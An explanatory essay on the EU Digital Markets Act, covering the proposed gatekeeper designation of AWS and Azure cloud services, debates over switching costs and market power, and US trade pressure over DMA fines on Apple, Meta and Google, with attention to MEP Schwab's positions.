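On 25 June 2026 the Commission told both companies its preliminary view that it should designate them. It called AWS and Azure the largest and second largest cloud services in the EU and an important gateway between businesses and their customers. According to the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), their investments and capacity seem to have far outpaced those of competitors, and their customers appear to face lock-in and high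 switching costs. The Commission added that AI tools had become decisive when businesses choose a cloud provider, and that AWS and Azure seemed to keep much of the new demand from AI. This is close to what Schwab had argued the year before.

Amazon answered that the EU already regulates the cloud through its Data Act, a law that makes it easier to switch providers. Microsoft complained that the Commission was ignoring the growing power of Google's cloud and Gemini, according to Foo in *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech “gatekeeper” rules*.

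The investigations were due to end in November 2026. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) says Bloomberg reported in early October that the Commission had drafted a decision to designate both services in November. No decision came that month. On 6 December, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) reported that two unnamed sources had told Reuters to expect the designations, but that the Commission had not confirmed them.

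### Does a cloud provider stand between businesses and customers?

ICLE mainly objects that the Commission confuses size with gatekeeping. An app store is clearly an important gateway between businesses and their customers, since developers reach phone owners through it. A business that runs its software on AWS uses it to make its product work and finds its customers elsewhere. ICLE points out that such a business also depends on electricity and payroll software, whose suppliers nobody considers gatekeepers.

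The Commission had previously accepted that Gmail and Outlook.com were not important gateways, although both exceeded the user thresholds. It had designated a service below the thresholds only once, when it designated Apple's iPadOS in April 2024. That was an easier case because iPadOS had about eleven times the required number of business users and was close to the threshold for end users.

The best reply is in the text of the law. Parliament and the Council put cloud computing on the list, and they must have known that cloud providers rarely deal with the public. The DMA's recitals, which explain its purpose, also refer to services that can "affect" large numbers of end users, and a service can do that without direct contact. If a gateway had to bring two groups together as an app store does, hardly any cloud provider could qualify and the listing would be pointless. For this reason, ICLE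 accepts that cloud services are eligible, but it insists that the Commission must still prove that AWS and Azure are each a bottleneck.

The Commission must also show that each company's position is entrenched, or foreseeably will be in the near future. The second possibility is the closest legal equivalent of Schwab's call to act before it is too late, but a general worry about delay will not be enough. When the EU's General Court annulled the designation of Facebook Marketplace, it criticised part of the Commission's reasoning as "vague and hypothetical". If the Commission bases a decision on the prediction that AI will entrench AWS's position, it would have to explain how, and roughly when.

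Being foreign doesn't make a company a gatekeeper, so Schwab's wish for a common European answer to American and Chinese strength should play no part in this test. ICLE cites figures showing that European providers' share of their home cloud market fell from about 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. That decline may justify public investment in European data centres.

### Switching costs, market shares and bundling

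The evidence on entrenchment is mixed. In 2024 Google, Amazon and Microsoft abolished or sharply cut the fees they charged departing customers for moving their data out. The Data Act will ban switching charges from 12 January 2027, for small providers as well as large ones. Part of Schwab's complaint is becoming outdated. The rest concerns systems built around one provider, which customers would still have to rewrite in order to switch. The Data Act also requires providers to remove technical barriers, but it is too early to know how well this will work.

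Many companies use more than one cloud. In a 2026 survey of 753 people who make decisions about cloud services, cited by ICLE, 83% said their organisation ran work on AWS and 79% on Azure, so at least 62% used both. Using several clouds gives customers some bargaining power, but British regulators have cautioned that these customers often keep different tasks on different clouds. A bank that runs its website on AWS and its office software on Azure may find either one as hard to move as it would with a single provider.

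AWS's share of the worldwide market fell from about 32% in 2021 to 28% in early 2026, when Microsoft had 21% and Google 14%, and specialised providers of computing power for AI had reached about 5%. ICLE takes these shifts as a sign of healthy competition. But the market had grown by 35% in a year, to $129 billion a quarter, so AWS's 28% was worth about $36 billion. A year earlier, its quarterly revenue would have been only about $31 billion even if it had still held 32%. AWS was selling more while losing share, which suggests that newer business was going elsewhere, but not that existing customers were leaving.

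ICLE argues that competition for new work also protects existing customers, because a provider that treats them badly will lose their next project. That is plausible for customers who have another project to offer. However, cloud providers negotiate large discounts with each customer individually, so they can offer new customers lower prices without doing the same for existing customers who cannot easily leave.

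The strongest evidence for Schwab's side comes from the UK. In January 2025, the week he spoke, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) provisionally found that AWS and Microsoft had for years earned cloud returns "substantially above their cost of capital", the return their investors required. Strong competition should normally erode such profits. According to ICLE, the CMA concluded in July 2025 that each company had significant market power in the UK, which it attributed to high barriers to entry. It also found that fees for moving data, technical obstacles and discounts for promised spending harmed competition.

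It also criticised Microsoft's software licences, which make it considerably more expensive to run Windows Server and the database SQL Server on a competing cloud than on Azure. This is the clearest case of a company using one product to sell another. Google complained to the Commission about Microsoft's practices in 2024 and withdrew the complaint in November 2025, after the cloud investigations began. The licences are a reason to act against Microsoft but not against Amazon.

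The CMA's inquiry group recommended that the regulator prioritise investigations of AWS and Azure under the British counterpart of the DMA. The CMA's board declined, and in March 2026 it accepted voluntary commitments on data fees and on making cloud services work together. ICLE argues this shows that milder measures were proportionate. But the CMA cannot enforce the commitments, and accepting them did not withdraw the finding of market power. The British findings are good evidence that AWS and Azure are entrenched, at least in the UK, but much weaker evidence that they are gateways, because the CMA was not applying the DMA's test.

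### The case for going further

The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, thinks the Commission is moving too slowly. It wants the Commission to designate the dominant AI assistants as virtual assistants immediately and to investigate whether foundation models, the general models on which other companies build products, need their own category. A company that controls such a model could cut off a start-up that depends on it or give it worse terms than others get. The institute wants new duties in the DMA because the present ones don't deal with this well.

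These proposals go well beyond what Schwab has specifically asked for, though they fit his wish to act before the market settles. They also show that the phrase "AI as a core platform service" leaves open which duties would apply. For example, a duty to offer users a choice of assistant would not help the start-up, which needs fair access to the model.

The Open Markets Institute also wants an investigation of Google's cloud. In its *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services*, European director Max von Thun warned that rules for Amazon and Microsoft alone could give Google an unfair advantage. Microsoft makes a similar argument, and ICLE thinks leaving Google out could make the designations easier to challenge in court. The DMA sets no market share at which a cloud provider becomes a gatekeeper, though Google's smaller share is an obvious reason to start with the other two.

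The institute and ICLE agree that the DMA's current duties fit the cloud badly. The Dutch competition authority, ACM, which is helping the Commission with the investigations, says designation would bring obligations on switching and on moving data between systems. The Data Act already covers much of that. The institute proposes designating the companies and adapting the duties, with stronger rules on bundling and discriminatory terms. ICLE says the Commission should have checked whether the duties fit before proposing to impose them.

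The timetable weakens ICLE's complaint a little. The Commission's report on the duties is due around May 2027. Companies have six months to comply after designation, so a designation in December 2026 would not bind them until June 2027. The report could lead the Commission to update the duties through a delegated act, which supplements a law without a full legislative procedure. The Commission would still have to draft and adopt the act, so AWS and Azure would probably spend some time under rules written mainly for app stores and search engines.

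## US pressure on EU digital rules

AWS and Azure belong to American companies, as do most of the services already under the DMA. The US government has complained about this since 2021, when the DMA was still a draft. Joe Biden's White House made the complaint and named Schwab, though people now associate the complaint with Donald Trump.

### The dispute of 2021

In May 2021, shortly before publishing his draft report, Schwab said that Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft were the "biggest problems" for EU competition policy. He wanted the DMA to deal with those five first, and perhaps with China's Alibaba as a sixth. He did not want to add a seventh company "to include a European gatekeeper just to please Biden".

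On 9 June, shortly before Biden's first visit to Brussels as president, the White House's National Security Council complained in an email to EU staff in Washington that Schwab wanted the DMA to "unquestionably target only the five biggest US firms". According to The Irish Times' *US warns EU against 'anti-American' tech policies*, which carried the Financial Times' report on the email, an official later said the Financial Times had cherry-picked excerpts and that the full text also pointed to common ground.

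The email overstated Schwab's remark, since he had also named a Chinese company. Reuters' *EU tech rules should only target dominant companies, EU lawmaker says* (2021) reported that his draft report was based on a platform's size and its impact on the internal market. Neither criterion depends on nationality. A lawmaker can also reasonably refuse to add a European company just for balance. But Schwab's draft would probably not have covered Booking, the obvious European candidate, and his remark made that look deliberate.

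Critics made use of it. *Implications of the Digital Markets Act for Transatlantic Cooperation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, accused Schwab of wanting to limit the law to non-European firms. *The EU Digital Markets Act* (2021), written by the law firm King & Spalding for the trade association CCIA, cited him in a legal argument. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, the EU has promised in many sectors to treat foreign service companies no worse than its own. The paper argues that even identical rules break this promise if they put foreign companies at a disadvantage, and that thresholds only American companies meet have this effect.

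The first step of that argument is sound, because neutrally worded rules can still discriminate. The second step assumed that European companies would never meet the thresholds, but Booking became a gatekeeper in 2024. The EU could also reply that it treats companies differently because of their market power. Google and a small search engine offer similar services, but businesses can do without the small one.

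The complaint continued after Biden's visit. In December 2021 his commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said the DMA and the Digital Services Act (DSA), a companion law on online content, would "disproportionately impact U.S.-based tech firms", as CCIA (2021) reported.

### The fines on Apple and Meta

Soon after returning to office in January 2025, Trump called EU penalties on American technology companies a "form of taxation" and "overseas extortion", according to Brussels Signal's *EU sharply trims DMA fines on Apple and Meta*. On 23 April, while the two sides were supposed to be negotiating over tariffs, the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million, the first fines under the DMA.

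Apple's case concerned "steering". Suppose a music service charges €10 a month on its website and €13 in its iPhone app, because Apple takes a commission on in-app sales. Under the DMA, the service may tell its app users about the cheaper offer and send them to it. The Commission found that Apple was preventing developers from doing this freely and ordered it to stop.

Meta had given Facebook and Instagram users a choice between paying for a subscription and letting it use their personal data for targeted advertising. The Commission decided that this "pay or consent" model forced users to consent unless they paid. According to Corlin's *EU fines Apple and Meta under digital rules amid trade spat*, Meta's fine covered March to November 2024, after which Meta changed the model.

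Schwab defended both decisions the same day in the EPP Group's *Fines against Apple and Meta also benefit the US economy* (2025). He denied that they were political or part of the trade dispute, and said they rested on clear legal provisions. He said of the fines, "It's not the amount that matters most", but the message that even the most powerful companies must obey the law. He added that Apple's violation had covered only one year and that future violations would cost it much more.

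Apple's fine of about $570 million was small, equal to about half a day of the company's sales. Apple had sales of about $391 billion in its 2024 financial year, so the legal maximum of 10% was about $39 billion, and the fine was 1.5% of that.

Apple seems to have worried more about the order to change its App Store terms than about the fine, which gives some support to Schwab's view that the amount was secondary. Apple had 60 days to comply before it risked daily penalties. For a company of its size, these could reach about $54 million a day and exceed the fine in 11 days. Apple announced new App Store terms in June 2025, just as the 60 days were running out.

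The argument is less convincing on deterrence. A company considering ignoring the next rule can see that a year of violations cost Apple half a day's sales. Schwab answered that a repeat violation would cost more, and the law does set a higher maximum fine for repeat violations. But the Commission had just stayed far below the ordinary maximum.

Schwab also said the decisions would benefit the US economy, because Europeans like American services and would now have more of them to choose from. He gave no figures, but many of the developers who pay Apple's commission are American, and some people in the American technology industry agree with him. Luther Lowe of Y Combinator, a Californian firm that invests in start-ups, said the DMA helps American companies gain market share, and he called a later US threat against the EU a betrayal of "little tech", according to LexisNexis. Y Combinator has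 an interest in the matter because its start-ups often compete with the gatekeepers. The benefit to American start-ups may also be smaller than the loss to Apple and Meta, in which case the decisions would not benefit the US economy overall.

### Does the DMA discriminate against American companies?

The White House said it would treat rules that "specifically target and undermine American companies" as barriers to trade, as quoted in Axios' *Trump's trade war collides with EU's moves on Big Tech*. Apple complained that it had to give away its technology for free. Joel Kaplan of Meta said that forcing the company to change its business model amounted to a "multi-billion-dollar tariff", and that Chinese and European companies operated under different standards.

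Kaplan's last claim misdescribes the law. Of the seven gatekeepers, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is Chinese and Booking is Dutch. Both must follow the same duties as the American gatekeepers for the services the Commission has designated. The Commission has also decided in favour of American companies. On the day of the fines, it closed a case about Apple's browser choices and another about Facebook Marketplace, which it no longer counted as a core platform service.

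A better version of the complaint concerns the law's effects. ITIF's *EU Regulatory Actions Against US Tech Companies Are a De Facto Tariff* (2025), from an American think tank that often defends large technology companies, points out that five of the first six gatekeepers were American. That alone proves little, since American companies run most of the world's largest platforms and any law about large platforms will mostly affect them.

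But lawmakers also chose which services to put on the list. Music streaming is not on it, and the market leader, Sweden's Spotify, is probably large enough to meet the DMA's financial test. The omission may be justified, because a record label can reach listeners through several services, whereas a developer who wants to reach iPhone owners has to deal with Apple. Schwab's joke about Biden did not help the EU's case, which would be stronger if the EU publicly explained its decision on each service.

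The courts offer a partial check on the Commission. Tageblatt's *EU-Gericht bestätigt Apples Status als digitaler Torwächter* (2026) reports that an EU court confirmed Apple's status as a gatekeeper on 8 July 2026. The judgment supports Schwab's claim that the DMA has a firm legal basis, but it was about Apple's designation and did not settle whether the fine was justified. An EU court is also unlikely to persuade Washington that an EU law is fair.

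### Did the tariff dispute influence the Commission?

Several reports suggest that US pressure influenced the Commission's fines on Apple and Meta in the companies' favour. In late March 2025, weeks before the fines, Commission officials told national governments that the amounts would be far below the maximum. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology researcher, told Brussels Signal that the Commission seemed to be keeping the fines as small as possible "so as not to annoy Trump".

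This was an outsider's guess. A Commission official told Corlin instead that the law was too new for the violations to have lasted long, and Schwab said much the same. Both explanations could be true, and the public evidence is not enough to distinguish between them. If tariffs did play a part, Schwab was wrong to say the decisions had nothing to do with trade, and Trump was also wrong to speak of extortion.

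Within months Schwab himself accused the Commission of political interference, in an antitrust investigation of Google's advertising technology outside the DMA. The news service MLex reported that the decision had stalled after lobbying by Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner. Schwab said the office of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had "blocked" the fine since May, and he warned against politicising a specific case, according to Briefly's *MEPs blast Commission over claims it blocked Google adtech fine*.

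Von der Leyen belongs to Schwab's own party, the CDU, so he had something to lose by making the accusation, which gives it some weight. But it seems inconsistent with the pressure he himself applied in the Google case in 2014, while that case was still open. He could reply that Parliament argues in public and doesn't decide cases, while the president's office can stop a decision without telling anyone. That difference is real, though competition officials would probably prefer no political pressure from either.

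The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025. Fortnam (2025) reported in *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines* that Trump responded by threatening an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. Section 301 lets the US government impose tariffs or other restrictions on countries whose trade practices it finds unfair.

### Threats, talks and delayed products

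In December 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative accused the EU of "discriminatory and harassing lawsuits, taxes, fines, and directives". It threatened fees and restrictions on European services and named possible targets, including SAP, Spotify, DHL and Mistral, according to MacRumors' *Trump Administration Threatens Retaliation Over EU's DMA and DSA Enforcement*. At a congressional hearing the same day, the Republican Scott Fitzgerald said the DMA's test is whether a company is "large, successful, and, most importantly, American". The Commission replied that its rules apply equally to all companies. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* cites an unnamed source as saying that a Section 301 case was in preparation.

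The threat was unusual because it went beyond tariffs on goods and targeted companies that had nothing to do with the DMA. Schwab wants to help European AI firms, which would be harder if Mistral, for example, lost American customers over a fine on Apple.

In 2025 the EU insisted that the DMA was not up for discussion in the tariff negotiations. In April 2026, however, Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said Washington was discussing it with the Commission "for the first time ever", as quoted in ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). Some members of Parliament were understandably suspicious, although discussing the law did not necessarily mean weakening it. When the Commission presented its review of the DMA to Parliament that month and saw no need for reform, Parliament called for much stronger enforcement. Schwab broadly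 agreed with the review.

The dispute also began to affect ordinary Europeans, which gave the companies a new argument. Apple held back Siri AI, its new assistant, from iPhones in the EU while it negotiated over compliance with the EU's digital rules. Euronews' *The EU's Digital Markets Act* (2026) said in June that the delay had turned a Brussels debate into a consumer issue. In October, Apple said it would not sell HomeView, a device for controlling the home, in the EU either, because the device depends on Siri AI.

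It is hard to say who is responsible for the delay, because outsiders can't tell how much of it is technical. Apple may find it difficult to open a new assistant to competitors without weakening privacy, but it also gains if annoyed customers blame Brussels. Either way, Europeans are going without a product that Americans can buy. Any assessment of Schwab's promise that enforcement would "further expand their choice" has to take this loss into account.

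### The Google fines of July 2026

Twenty-five members of Congress urged Trump on 21 July 2026 to open trade investigations into the EU's technology rules (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). Two days later, the Commission fined Google €890 million in two decisions under the Digital Markets Act: €460 million for ranking its own services above competitors' in its search results, and €430 million for restricting app developers who wanted to send customers to cheaper offers outside Google Play (European Commission, 2026, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*).

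The first practice had also prompted Schwab's 2014 resolution. The Commission reached its decision about 28 months after the DMA's duties began to apply, more than twice as long as it had taken for Apple and Meta.

The fines also provide a rough test of Schwab's prediction that penalties would rise. The last column of the table below compares each fine with 10% of the company's worldwide sales in the previous financial year. Those sales were about $391 billion for Apple, $165 billion for Meta and $403 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet.

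| Company and practice | Date | Fine | Share of the legal maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, steering in the App Store | April 2025 | €500 million | 1.5% |
| Meta, "pay or consent" | April 2025 | €200 million | 1.4% |
| Google, ranking in Search | July 2026 | €460 million | 1.3% |
| Google, steering in Google Play | July 2026 | €430 million | 1.2% |

By this measure the penalties have not risen. Schwab was talking about future violations by Apple, and Google had no earlier DMA decision against it, so the higher limit for repeat offenders did not apply. But the DMA was no longer new in 2026, and the Commission still imposed just over 1% of the maximum. The law's newness therefore does not seem to fully explain the low fines of 2025.

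According to Fortune (2026), Google's Kent Walker called the decision "product degradation" for the benefit of a few complainants and said the DMA forces Google to remove popular features such as instant prices. Dirk Auer argued in ICLE's *EU's €890 Million Google Fines Double Down on the DMA's Failures* (2026) that earlier remedies had measurably harmed consumers, while the benefits remained speculative. Industry groups welcomed the ruling on Search in a joint statement, CER's *Commission decision against Alphabet under Article 6(5) DMA* (2026), but said it was still unclear how Google would comply in practice.

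Greer responded within hours in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026). He said that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire" and described the EU's other recent DMA measures against Google as forced technology transfer. He also compared Google's fines to a contribution to the EU budget. The new fines are less than half a percent of that budget, which is close to €200 billion a year, so they are a poor way to raise money.

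On 24 July Trump promised an immediate Section 301 investigation, a "substantial TARIFF" and the complete reversal of the penalties. MacRumors' *Trump Vows to Reverse EU Fines Against Apple and Other Tech Companies* reproduces his post, where he says that the fines reached such levels under Biden and that Google's latest one came "without explanation". The Commission had explained that fine the day before, and it imposed its first two fines of more than €1 billion on Google in 2017 and 2018, during Trump's first term. A president can't cancel an EU fine, but tariffs could be very expensive for European exporters who have no part in the dispute.

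The best-known reaction from Parliament came from Bernd Lange, the German Social Democrat who leads its work on trade. He expected further American action, according to Euronews' *'Expect more action from the US after the Google fine,' Top MEP* (2026). The German and English-language press do not seem to have reported any comment from Schwab on the Google fines, which is surprising because he was quick to defend the smaller fines in 2025.

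A new investigation would take months, according to TTNews' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*, although Trump could instead revive an old one into European digital taxes. It is unclear whether the new investigation has formally begun. Under conditions that Parliament attached to the 2025 trade deal and later softened, the EU can suspend the deal if the United States has not carried out its side by the end of 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe.
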